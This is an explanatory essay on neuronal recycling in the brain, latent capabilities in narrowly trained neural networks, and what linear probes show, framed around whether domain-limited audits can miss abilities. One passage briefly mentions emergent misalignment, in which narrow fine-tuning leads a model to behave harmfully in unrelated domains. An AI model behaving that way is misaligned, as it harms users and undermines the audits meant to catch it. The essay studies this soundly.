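# Repurposed circuits and latent capabilities in narrowly trained neural networks

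## The question and the background it needs

Neuronal recycling is a hypothesis about how people learn skills too recent for the brain to have evolved for them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed it in 2007, with reading as the main example. They argued that learning to read takes over a part of the brain whose older function was close to what reading needs, and that the new skill inherits the limits of that part. Neural reuse is the broader claim that brains commonly put circuits established for one purpose to other purposes, often without losing the original one. Something that looks similar sometimes happens in artificial neural networks, when a model trained on one kind of data can perform a task involving a very different kind.

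Two cases involving the programming language Python show the resemblance. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to program 'recycles' preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms*, scanned the brains of 22 college students before and after a first programming course. They found that a reasoning network already distinguished "for" loops (repeat a step) from "if" conditionals (take a step only when some condition holds) before the course began. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested a language model trained only on text from before 1931. Given a few sample Python programs to learn from, the model solved some of the simplest exercises.

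Both the students and the model seem to have relied partly on something that was in place before they saw any Python. If people learn programming with circuits that served older functions, should we expect a network trained on one narrow kind of data to have abilities that somebody could use in domains nobody intended? The answer matters to anyone who has to audit such a network, that is, to establish what it can do. The natural way to audit a model of DNA is to test it on DNA, which could miss abilities in other domains.

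### Brain regions, population codes and decoding

A brain region is a patch of tissue that researchers identify by its location and by what activates it. The standard example in work on reading is the visual word form area, on the underside of the brain towards the back left. It becomes selective for strings of letters only after a person learns to read, as Saldaña Ulloa (2026) recounts in *Reading Without a Reader*. Regions that tend to work together form a network. Much of the research on programming concerns the fronto-parietal network, which spans the frontal and parietal lobes.

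In a population code, the pattern of activity across many neurons carries information, rather than the activity of any single neuron or the total. Suppose four neurons fire at rates of 3, 1, 3 and 1 when a person reads a loop, and at 1, 3, 1 and 3 when the same person reads a conditional. The average rate is 2 both times, so a researcher who measures only the region's overall activity will see no difference, even though the pattern perfectly distinguishes the two.

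Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow it by several seconds. It records these changes in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each of which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. To decode what kind of program a person is reading, researchers scan people reading many programs, train a simple classifier on some of the voxel patterns with their correct labels ("for" or "if"), and test it on the rest. With two equally common labels, guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy reliably above that means the pattern across voxels carries information about the kind of program. *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code*, for instance, used a linear support vector machine, which finds the weighted sum of voxel signals that best separates two classes. *Expert Programmers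 Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code* found higher decoding accuracy in programmers who were better at sorting code into the categories being decoded.

Popular accounts tend to overstate what fMRI can show. In *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, a Johns Hopkins University article about the programming course, Rosen (2025) writes that the same neurons responded before and after the course. fMRI can show similar patterns across voxels, but it cannot show that the same neurons responded, because different neurons within each voxel could produce similar patterns.

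### Weights, activations and ways of training

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the output. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input while the weights stay the same. Weights therefore correspond loosely to the strengths of connections between neurons, and activations to the neurons' firing. Researchers can decode activations in almost the same way as they decode firing, by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read some property from them.

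Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its input layer turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of middle layers, and the output layer then computes a probability for every possible next token. Attention heads are the parts of the middle layers that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head scores the earlier positions and copies information forward from those that score highest. Heads can also combine into circuits. For example, if a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and has now reached another "Dr", an induction circuit finds the earlier "Dr" and raises the probability of "Okafor", the word that followed it. The same procedure works for words other than names and for languages other than English.

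Developers usually train a language model in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clean example. In pretraining, the researchers trained a network with 7.24 billion weights to predict the next token in 54 billion tokens of writing from 1700 to 1913, mostly books, going through the collection about two and a half times. The resulting model could continue text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data. The smaller of their two fine-tuning sets held only 1,000 examples of an instruction and a suitable answer, but it was enough to make the model respond to requests. They froze the original weights, meaning they left them unchanged, and trained a small number of added ones. Freezing lets researchers test how far the old weights can support a new task.

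In in-context learning, a model works out a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) defines this in a way that applies to any kind of data. A task is a hidden rule $f$ that turns inputs into outputs. The model receives worked examples $(x_1, f(x_1)), \ldots, (x_n, f(x_n))$ and then a new input $x$, and it succeeds if its output equals $f(x)$.

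For strings of four binary digits, the example 0011 → 1100 fits both "reverse the string" and "flip every digit". A second example, 0111 → 1110, rules out flipping. A model that has inferred the reversal rule should then output 1000 for 0001. Each further example can eliminate more wrong rules, so researchers look for accuracy that rises with the number of examples.

### Narrow training and narrow fine-tuning

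Narrow training means training from scratch on one restricted kind of data. Evo2, the model that Breslow and colleagues studied, learned from DNA sequences, which use an alphabet of four letters. The pre-1931 model is narrow in a much weaker sense. Its 260 billion tokens include scientific journals, patents and case law, which contain plenty of arithmetic and careful reasoning, but nothing about digital computers. "Narrow" therefore describes the kind of data, not the amount, and in each case we need to ask exactly what the data leave out.

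The claim that a model was trained only on old text also needs checking. Levine and colleagues found that their model could name the US president of 1936, a sign that later text had slipped past their filters. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and web addresses from their scanned books. Because fine-tuning on answers written by a present-day model would reintroduce present-day language, they built every answer from words in a pre-1913 source document, plus a short list of function words. However, a present-day model, Claude Opus, wrote the instructions for their smaller set, which human reviewers then checked for leaks. Leakage is a rival explanation for any surprising ability in a narrowly trained model, but it is more plausible for some abilities than for others. A stray newspaper from 1936 could explain how a model knows that year's president, but not how it can use Python.

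In narrow fine-tuning, by contrast, developers take a model already trained on much of the web and train it a little further on one small topic. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers to economics questions, and its answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same political direction. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated domains. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which the fine-tuning amplifies features that the model acquired in pretraining.

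That account explains why we can learn little about narrow training from such results. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had already been trained on many opinions about criminal justice, and on text that reflects which opinions people tend to hold together. Graham and colleagues could shift the original model in the same direction, though much less, by putting five of the economics answers in its prompt. It is surprising that so little can shift a model trained on such a wide range of text. With a DNA model, the puzzle is where an ability outside biology would come from.

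### The argument in four premises

The reasoning that leads from brains to audits goes like this:

1. People acquire cultural skills by redirecting older brain circuits.
2. Those circuits already performed a computation close to the new one before instruction.
3. Networks trained on narrow data also acquire computations more general than their task.
4. People can turn those computations to other domains at low cost.

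Therefore an audit confined to a model's intended domain can miss capabilities.

Premises 3 and 4 would support the conclusion by themselves. Premises 1 and 2 are about brains and make 3 and 4 more credible only by analogy, so the brain research could be right and the claim about networks wrong, or the other way round. Saldaña Ulloa points to an obvious weakness in the analogy: a transformer has no older, evolved circuits to recycle. A defender can answer that the network's earlier training gives it something to recycle, and that adapting it to a new domain is like sending a student to a programming course. Much of the dispute is about whether that answer is good enough.

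Premise 1 would be false if learners built the circuits they need from nothing. Liu and Bedny raise this possibility themselves, writing that the brain's maps for a new skill could emerge during learning, "as they do in artificial neural networks". Evidence for it would be a pattern of activity that separates loops from conditionals after the course and has no counterpart before it. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the result to artificial networks, because it uses them as the example of a process that brains turn out not to follow.

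One can grant premise 1 and still deny premise 2. A region might take on programming because it is active during any hard task, even if it never did anything much like a loop before. The imaging results don't rule this out. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned programmers with an average of 11 years of experience and found that understanding code uses a mainly left-sided fronto-parietal network that formal logic also uses. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* attributes code comprehension mainly to the multiple demand system, a set of regions on both sides of the brain used for mathematics, logic and general problem solving, and reports weak or no responses in the language system. Yet the support vector machine in *Contribution of the language network*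 distinguished loops from conditionals more accurately in language cortex than anywhere else. Premise 2 holds up well if the older function was logic, but if it was effortful thinking of any kind, calling it "close to the new one" means little.

Premise 2 would also fail if the pattern seen before the course came from something incidental, such as the wording of the program descriptions. The students read these in plain English before they knew Python, and a description of a loop probably uses different words from a description of a conditional. Also, "older" means only older than the course. Bedny told Rosen that "we might even be born with it", but undergraduates have had a dozen years of school mathematics, so scanning them cannot show whether it is innate.

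Premise 3 is false if narrow training teaches a network only the regularities of its own data. A DNA model would then learn genes and repeats but fail at an arbitrary rule. Breslow and colleagues gave Evo2 rules over strings of eight binary digits, written in DNA letters, and its accuracy rose with the number of examples. With a single example it did far worse than always guessing the most common output, so the evidence for learning comes from the trials with many examples. Even if the ability is real, the premise could still fail because the network's design might produce it whatever the training data. Researchers can check this by running the same test on an untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights. If the control does as well as the trained network, training contributed nothing to the ability.

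Premise 4 has no definite meaning until we define "low cost". A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but that a small, stated amount of adaptation brings out. That amount is the adaptation budget, which specifies the number of examples, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of computation. Bringing out an ability the model already has is called elicitation, which differs from teaching the model a new one. If adapting a DNA model to a task takes as much data and computation as training a fresh network on it, the old computations saved nothing, and premise 4 is false for that task. The premise can also hold for trivial tasks and fail for useful ones. So far, the pre-1931 model has succeeded only on trivial tasks, since its correct programs were all one-liners or small edits of the examples.

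The conclusion is only that an audit *can* miss something. Refuting it would require showing that tests inside the intended domain reveal, or at least reliably predict, whatever a model can do outside it. Evo2 is already evidence against that. Biologists had tested it extensively, including on protein fitness and the effects of genetic variants, but as far as Breslow and colleagues know, nobody had looked for in-context learning of this kind. The ability those tests missed, solving small puzzles with binary strings, is harmless. The conclusion gives an auditor reason to worry only if premise 4 holds for consequential tasks, on a budget that a real user could afford.

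## How new cultural skills reuse older brain circuits

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and for most of its history few people could read, so natural selection has had too little time to build a circuit for reading. Yet the visual word form area lies in much the same place in all literate adults, whatever their language and script. Dehaene and Cohen proposed neuronal recycling to reconcile these facts.

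### What the hypothesis requires

Rathkopf's *Neural Reuse and the Nature of Evolutionary Constraints* quotes Dehaene and Cohen's 2007 definition of a "neuronal niche", which a cultural skill must find in order to be learned. The niche is a set of circuits that are both "sufficiently close to the required function" and plastic enough for learning to redirect a good part of them. The learner inherits the biases and limits those circuits already had.

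Those leftover biases give researchers something to test, and graphs supply a good example because people invented them only in the past three centuries. Ciccione and Dehaene (2026), in *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, propose that we judge the trend in a scatterplot with the circuit that finds which way an object, such as a fork, is pointing. Such a circuit would find the long axis of the cloud of points, the line that minimises the squared perpendicular distances. A statistician who knows that only the vertical coordinate is noisy would minimise the squared vertical distances instead. If $s_{xx}$ and $s_{yy}$ are the variances of the two coordinates and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance, the two slopes are

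$$b_{\text{vertical}} = \frac{s_{xy}}{s_{xx}}, \qquad b_{\text{axis}} = \frac{s_{yy}-s_{xx}+\sqrt{(s_{yy}-s_{xx})^2+4s_{xy}^2}}{2s_{xy}}.$$

When both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the least-squares regression line has a slope of 0.5, while the long axis of the cloud of points has a slope of 1. People asked to place the best line choose the long axis, even when all the noise is vertical. They also underestimate correlations. Their ratings grow roughly as $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so a correlation of 0.6 looks like 0.2, and 0.8 looks like 0.4. Since $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is proportional to the area of an ellipse drawn around the points, this suggests that people judge correlation by how compact the cloud is. Squeezing the same points into a smaller part of the figure makes the correlation look stronger, though $r$ hasn't changed.

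The brain scans in the same paper are weaker evidence about the underlying computation than the mistakes people make with graphs. Twenty people with a background in science or mathematics looked at scatterplots and judged either the trend or whether there were more triangles or diamonds. They also looked at objects and judged either the object's tilt or whether it belonged in a kitchen. Judging trends and judging tilts both engaged an area on the right side of the visual cortex. If graph reading had recycled that area in the way reading recycles the word area, we might expect more activity there in people who are better with graphs. The researchers found no such relation, though they point out that their participants were all good at mathematics.

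According to Ciccione and Dehaene, recycling a brain circuit for a new function does not have to drive out the old one, though many readers misunderstand the term that way. For example, people in nearly every culture make masks that distort the human face, and recognising such a mask probably uses the ordinary face circuit without changing it much.

### Reuse, exaptation and the visual cortex of blind people

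According to *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010), brain circuits can acquire new uses during evolution as well as normal development. The new use need not be cultural or resemble the old one.

Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, give the main evidence. One analysis divided the brain into 78 regions and checked which of them were active in 1,138 imaging tasks from 11 domains, such as vision, emotion and reasoning. The average region was active in 95 tasks spread over nine domains. Another analysis asked whether different domains use the same regions in the same combinations. For each domain, the researchers listed the regions involved and the pairs of regions that were active together more often than chance would predict. They measured the overlap between two domains as

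$$D = \frac{2\,o_{1,2}}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of items on the two lists and $o_{1,2}$ is the number they share. The average overlap was 0.60 for regions but only 0.09 for pairs. Random networks of the same size gave 0.50 and 0.14. Different domains therefore tend to use the same regions with different partners. This could be an effect of coarse measurement, since each region holds millions of neurons and two tasks may use different ones. Splitting the brain into about a thousand smaller regions reduced the diversity, but the regions with enough data still served about five domains each.

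Anderson and Dehaene disagree about what determines which brain region a new skill uses. Rathkopf quotes Anderson as arguing that the cognitive domains that share a region are too varied for similarity to explain why they share it. If Anderson is right, premise 1 (people redirect older circuits) could be true of almost every skill even if premise 2 (those circuits already did something similar) is true of only a few.

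In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped for one role and that later took on another. The usual example is feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. Exaptation changes a species over many generations, whereas neuronal recycling happens within one person's life and doesn't change the genes, so the children of readers still have to learn to read. Anderson uses "exapted" for both, so the literature doesn't always distinguish the two terms.

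Bedny (2024), in *Neuroplasticity*, reports that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to braille, spoken sentences and tests of verbal memory. This cortex never received its usual input, so it had no working visual function to build on. Some researchers think it has switched from low-level vision to language, while others think it performs its original computation on input from another sense. If it has switched to language, then a new function does not generally have to be close to the cortex's old one. A defender of recycling can reply that reorganisation on this scale happens only when people lack a sense from birth, whereas a student starting a Python course has a brain whose circuits are nearly all in use.

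### Distance and difficulty

In *Dehaene's First Law*, published by Edge, Dehaene infers from the requirement of closeness that something new is harder to learn the further its function is from the circuit's older one. When the two functions are very close, the old circuit can supply a fast, unconscious answer to a modern problem, which Dehaene suggests is what we call intuition.

Scatterplots fit the corollary. Preschool children, unschooled adults in Namibia and even baboons can tell whether a noisy cloud of points is going up or down. Mirror images also fit it, as a case where the older circuit makes learning harder. The visual system treats most objects as the same when they face the other way. This helps with recognizing a cup but makes it harder to tell "b" from "d", so children have to learn an exception for letters.

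Both examples rely on judging how close a new skill is to an older function. Without an independent measure of that distance, the corollary is circular, since we would call a skill distant because people find it hard and then explain the difficulty by the distance. Rathkopf raises this problem by asking in what respect the functions have to be similar. Dehaene's earlier answer seemed to be that they must be similar in content. On that view, the future word area already prefers certain shapes, which is why the world's scripts use them. A 2018 study by Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues made this view harder to maintain. They scanned children as they learned to read, identified the voxels that became each child's word area, and looked back at earlier scans of the same voxels. Before the children could read, those voxels showed much less preference for any kind of image than researchers had believed.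 Dehaene and colleagues then emphasised connections, such as whether a patch of cortex receives detailed input from the centre of gaze and whether it sends output to language areas.

*The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) uses the idea of connections to give a more specific account of closeness. Readers turn print into speech in two ways. They can sound out an invented word such as "lerm" because English spelling is partly regular, but they have to learn "yacht" whole. Older skills rely on the same two kinds of link. Lip-reading uses regular relations between mouth shapes and sounds, while naming an object uses an arbitrary link between its appearance and its name. The word area lies where the pathways for these two skills diverge, and studies of infants and of children who cannot yet read suggest that it is already connected to language areas.

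This explanation is better than a shared preference for shapes, but it changes what premise 2 can mean. The whole pathway was converting what the child saw into words long before the child saw a letter, but the patch that later becomes the word area may have had little more than a good location. Whether the old computation was close to the new one depends on whether "the circuit" means the whole pathway or only that patch.

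### Whether the hypothesis can fail

Ciccione and Dehaene argue that every cultural invention must recycle older brain areas, because by definition it goes beyond what evolution provided and so has to encroach on areas that initially did something else. They were replying to a referee who objected that, if recycling is a useful idea, it should be possible to name a cultural invention that doesn't recycle anything. They instead offer a testable prediction about variation. Because cortex is not equally good at learning everything everywhere, people and cultures should differ only within limits in how they acquire a major invention, which areas they use for it and how those areas work.

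The reply greatly weakens premise 1. An adult brain has no large unused area for new skills, so any new skill must use tissue that was already doing something. This would be just as true if learning overwrote circuits at random. The weak form of premise 1 is safe only because no brain scan could be evidence against it.

Claims that a particular skill reuses an older circuit can be tested. If people had fitted the same line to scatterplots that a statistician would, Ciccione and Dehaene would have lost one of their best arguments. If the word area were in a different place in every reader, that would count heavily against the whole account of reading. Its consistent location is weaker support for the account than it seems, though, because other theories can also explain it. Bedny mentions an alternative, "cognitive gadgets", which puts more weight on mechanisms that people build from scratch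 through general-purpose learning. Such learning, combined with fixed connections, would also put the word area in the same place each time. To separate these accounts, researchers have to find out what the tissue was doing before the person learned to read.

### Letters in monkeys that have never read

Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, studied four macaques with no training on letters. They implanted electrodes and recorded from 510 sites in inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. For comparison, they recorded from 277 sites in V4, which provides most of its input. Each site usually picked up the firing of several neurons, a far finer resolution than an fMRI voxel. The monkeys watched a stream of letters, English words and nonsense strings. They were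 rewarded for keeping their gaze steady, so the procedure did not teach them to tell the strings apart.

The researchers then defined 30 tasks. Twenty involved detecting a particular letter, eight involved detecting a particular pair of letters, and two involved distinguishing English words from nonsense. The researchers used a linear decoder, which uses a weighted sum of the firing rates, to extract the answers from the recordings. The monkeys did not perform the tasks themselves. The researchers fitted the decoder's weights on 90% of the strings and tested it on the rest. They chose this simple method because a single downstream neuron could do something similar by weighting its inputs.

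On 308 words and 308 nonsense strings, the decoder was right 76% of the time with inferior temporal cortex and 57% with V4, where chance was 50%. Six baboons that another group had trained on the same kind of task reached a median of 72%. The decoder for inferior temporal cortex also tended to make errors on the same strings as the baboons. Its pattern of performance correlated with theirs at 0.64, close to the correlation of 0.67 between a typical baboon and the others. For V4, the correlation with the baboons was 0.11.

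V4's smaller number of recording sites can't explain the gap, because about 250 sites in inferior temporal cortex were enough to match the median baboon. The term "word recognition" overstates what the task required, however, because the monkeys and baboons knew no English and could use only the look of its spelling. Even a rough sense of which letters were present would help, since every nonsense string had one vowel and three consonants, while many four-letter English words have two vowels.

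The information was spread thinly over the whole population of sites. None was a word detector, and the 10% or so with a weak preference for words or for nonsense were not clustered together. Literate people have a patch of cortex that strongly prefers text, so schooling clearly adds something. But the decoders needed few examples to find what was already there, with a median of 48 across the 30 tasks. The number of labelled examples a simple readout requires could serve as the independent measure of distance that Dehaene's corollary needs, with fewer examples indicating that the old function is closer to the new one.

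There was also a hint of an inherited bias. The decoders treated two letters as slightly more alike when one resembled the other's left-right mirror image (average similarity 0.11) than when it resembled the other upside down (−0.03). This is consistent with children's confusion of "b" and "d", but the difference is small and the set contained no exact mirror pairs, so it is not convincing evidence of a connection.

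For reading, premise 2 has direct support from the brains of monkeys that had never learned to read. But inferior temporal cortex supports many visual distinctions, as Rajalingham and colleagues note. The last layer of an artificial network that models the visual pathway did about as well as the monkeys' cortex on the same tasks. If a general-purpose description of shapes needs little change to support reading, it also needs little change to distinguish mushrooms, faces or makes of car. Such a circuit would be a good starting point for any visual skill, but its usefulness for letters would tell us little about skills that are not visual.

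### Whether words displace faces

If learning to read redirects part of the visual cortex, the functions that part used to serve might suffer. Researchers have studied the effect on faces most, and their results conflict. In adults who never learned to read, the region that readers use for words responds to faces. One study that followed children through elementary school found that some cortex that had responded most to limbs came to respond most to words. Other studies found that the future word area had no particular preference before children learned to read, and that literate people are better at recognising faces and objects. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, and people who never went to school differ from people who did in many ways besides reading.

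In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 48 children aged about five to one of two summer camps, each with 30 hours of teaching over two weeks. One camp taught letters and how to sound out short words. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening, without any text. Before and after the camps, the researchers showed the children faces, cars and made-up words, and measured their responses with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. If words take over cortex that responded to other things, children at the letter camp should come to respond more to words and less to faces or cars.

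Children in the letter camp learned more letters and could sound out more strings than children in the spoken-language group. In the region where the word area usually develops, the balance between responses to words and cars also changed differently in the two groups, mainly because responses to words fell in the spoken-language group, which no theory had predicted. Responses to words rose in the letter group, but the rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance. That group's responses to faces and cars did not fall significantly, even after the researchers added 16 more children who had taken the letter course. Within the letter group, children whose response to words rose more also tended to show a bigger rise for faces, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation would have been negative if responses to words had grown at the expense of responses to faces. Alertness could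 explain the positive correlation, since children who were more awake at the second session may have responded more to everything.

The trial is good evidence that the first weeks of reading do not reduce children's response to faces, but it provides little evidence about the following years. After two weeks, neither group had a significant preference for words over other images, so there was no new word area that could have displaced the response to faces. The children whose limb areas shrank, by contrast, had been at school for years. Magnetoencephalography also blurs neighbouring areas together, including the word area and the face areas right next to it in the left hemisphere.

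Yeatman and colleagues call competition for cortical territory the core tenet of recycling as it applies to literacy. Two years later, Ciccione and Dehaene wrote that recycling may involve competition but doesn't have to. They can reasonably define their own term, but they can't then count the displacement of face responses as support for recycling and treat its absence as irrelevant. Both views are compatible with Premise 1, which requires only that people redirect an older circuit to something new. If the old function remains intact, the result looks more like Anderson's account, in which circuits have several uses.

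### Before and after a Python course

Reading is a favourable case for recycling because letters are visual objects and the older circuit recognises visual objects. Programming is a harder test. In *Learning to program 'recycles' preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms*, Liu and Bedny scanned students twice. The students could not read Python at the first scan, so the researchers gave them plain-English descriptions, known as pseudocode, and used real Python in the second. They located each student's reasoning network in separate tests, so they could not pick whichever region gave the best result.

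This network, mostly on the left side of the brain, was active for pseudocode before the course and for Python after it, and its activity patterns differed between loops and conditionals both times. That alone would not show that the students represented the algorithms the same way before and after the course, because a region could separate loops from conditionals by one pattern in English and by an unrelated pattern in Python.

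Liu and Bedny therefore used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relations between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Suppose a student reads programs A and B, which are loops, and program C, which is a conditional. Before the course, the similarity between activity patterns is 0.8 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Afterwards, the figures are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs keep the same order of similarity, so the network still groups the programs in the same way, even if every individual pattern has changed. The researchers found this kind of shared information across the two scans. In *Unleash our inner programmers, without AI*, Liu explains that the comparison reflects which algorithms do similar things.

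The result counts against the idea that the course created the distinction between loops and conditionals. But the pseudocode may have tested a skill the students already had, since a student who can follow "go through the list and add up the numbers" already understands a loop. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish working out what the symbols in a program mean from carrying out the procedure in your head. The course taught the symbols, but pseudocode tests the procedure, which people may be able to carry out without knowing any programming.

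If the shared patterns come from the procedure, the students learned a new way to use an ability they already had. This may not count as reuse under Rathkopf's definition, which requires a circuit's two functions to be conceptually distinct, in the way that carrying soup in a coffee mug is a new use and carrying hotter coffee is not. Following a procedure written in Python may be the same function as following it in English, with different input. A defender of recycling can fairly reply that reading is similar, because a child who learns to read connects print to a language she already speaks. But this implies that the old and new computations were practically identical in the part of the skill that Liu and Bedny measured before the course. The scans with pseudocode provide no baseline for the part that was really new.

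The study also did not test Dehaene's corollary for programming. If the older representations make the new skill easier to learn, students with clearer patterns before the course should have learned Python faster. Liu told JNeurosci, the journal that published the study, that the team had not looked for a correlation between neural responses and learning outcomes.

### Logic or general effort

Researchers dispute whether the older function really was logic. The two main studies of experienced programmers both appeared in 2020. In one, Liu and colleagues showed programmers a short Python function, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. For comparison, the programmers memorised scrambled code. They also did separate tasks involving formal logic, algebra, sentences and conflicting rules. The brain areas active for code overlapped most with those active for logic.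 The overlaps with algebra, language and the conflict task were smaller and did not differ significantly from each other.

The programmers took longer over scrambled code than over real code, yet the network was more active for real code, which is hard to explain if the network responds only to difficulty. A classifier distinguished loops from conditionals with 65% to 68% accuracy in the frontal, parietal and temporal regions, and 56% in early visual cortex. These results are harder to interpret because people also took longer to answer questions about loops (1.85 seconds on average, against 1.60 for conditionals), so the classifier could partly have been detecting differences in time or effort.

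Ivanova and colleagues instead had 24 Python programmers solve some problems in code and others in plain sentences that described the same operations. Another 19 people did the same with ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures instead of text. Because the operations matched, subtracting the brain's response to sentences from its response to code should isolate the work of reading the program. For both languages, this difference appeared throughout the multiple demand system, on both sides of the brain. For Python, 17 of the system's 20 regions responded more to code than to sentences. Three regions in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python than to a hard memory task, but the researchers attributed this to the content of the problems. They concluded that no part of the system specialises in code.

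The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues compared real code with scrambled code, which contains no procedure to carry out, so the activity they found, mainly on the left, included the work of following the procedure. Ivanova and colleagues removed that contribution and found activity on both sides. They also report that the activity due to the content of the Python problems was stronger on the left. Plausibly, the left-sided reasoning network works through the algorithm while the broader system helps with the unfamiliar task of reading code. If so, premise 2 has good support for the part of programming that Liu and Bedny's students could already do. For the part the course taught them, the older function may have been only general concentration on hard tasks.

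Language areas may also contribute to reading code. *Language as "assistive technology" for programming*, a conference poster by Liu and Bedny (2025), describes brain scans of 30 undergraduates who had finished an introductory Python course. When the students read code, their language areas were much less active than their reasoning network, but activity patterns in the language areas still distinguished loops from conditionals in both Python and pseudocode. In two areas associated with high-level language processing, a classifier trained on one format also worked on the other, so the patterns there did not depend only on how Python looks. Activity peaked earlier in the language areas than in the reasoning network, and Liu and Bedny suggest that the language areas form a quick gist of the algorithm, which the reasoning network then works out in detail. The timing is at most weak evidence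 for this, because blood flow responds faster in some parts of the brain than in others.

Activity in the quieter language areas also differs between loops and conditionals, so it is risky to assume that the most active region is the "recycled" circuit. The older function could still be logic, general effort or language, which differ greatly in how close they are to programming. More decoding of the same kind is unlikely to settle this, because a scan can show that a region's activity differs between loops and conditionals without showing that the student needs that region to understand either.

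## What it shows that information can be read from a network

Researchers who study artificial networks also need to know whether a pattern of activity matters to the task, but they have better tools for finding out. They can record every activation exactly, and they can change activations during a calculation to see whether the output changes.

People cite decoding results in support of three different claims: that information is present in a network's activations, that the network uses it for the task it learned, and that the network could use it for a new task. Premise 4, that people can reuse a narrow network's computations in other domains with little effort, depends on the third claim, but a successful probe usually shows only that the information is present.

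### How a linear probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the network, run it on many inputs and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers $h$ for each input. They label every input with the property they are looking for, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes the probability of "yes" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

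where $w$ holds one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has learned $w=(1,\ 0.5)$ and $b=-0.5$. For an input with $h=(2,-1)$, the sum $w\cdot h+b$ is $2-0.5-0.5=1$, which gives a probability of about 0.73, so the probe answers "yes".

Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

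where $y_i$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The last term keeps the weights small, so that the probe relies less on quirks of its training examples. For a property with many possible values, the probe has a row of weights for each value and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$, where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers then measure accuracy on inputs that the probe did not see in training. Rajalingham and colleagues' decoders for letters worked in much the same way, with firing rates in place of activations.

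Some researchers instead use nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks with a hidden layer. These can extract information that no weighted sum could, but they can also compute more of the answer themselves.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If the activations distinguish the inputs, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "the" always as a plural noun. Grammar doesn't help with this task,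 so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was also far better at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may have been higher only because it makes individual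 words easier to recognise.

Control tasks don't cleanly separate what the probe learned from what the network already encoded. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out properties through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. When a network represents word identity clearly, random labels are easier to memorise, which undermines the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on them.

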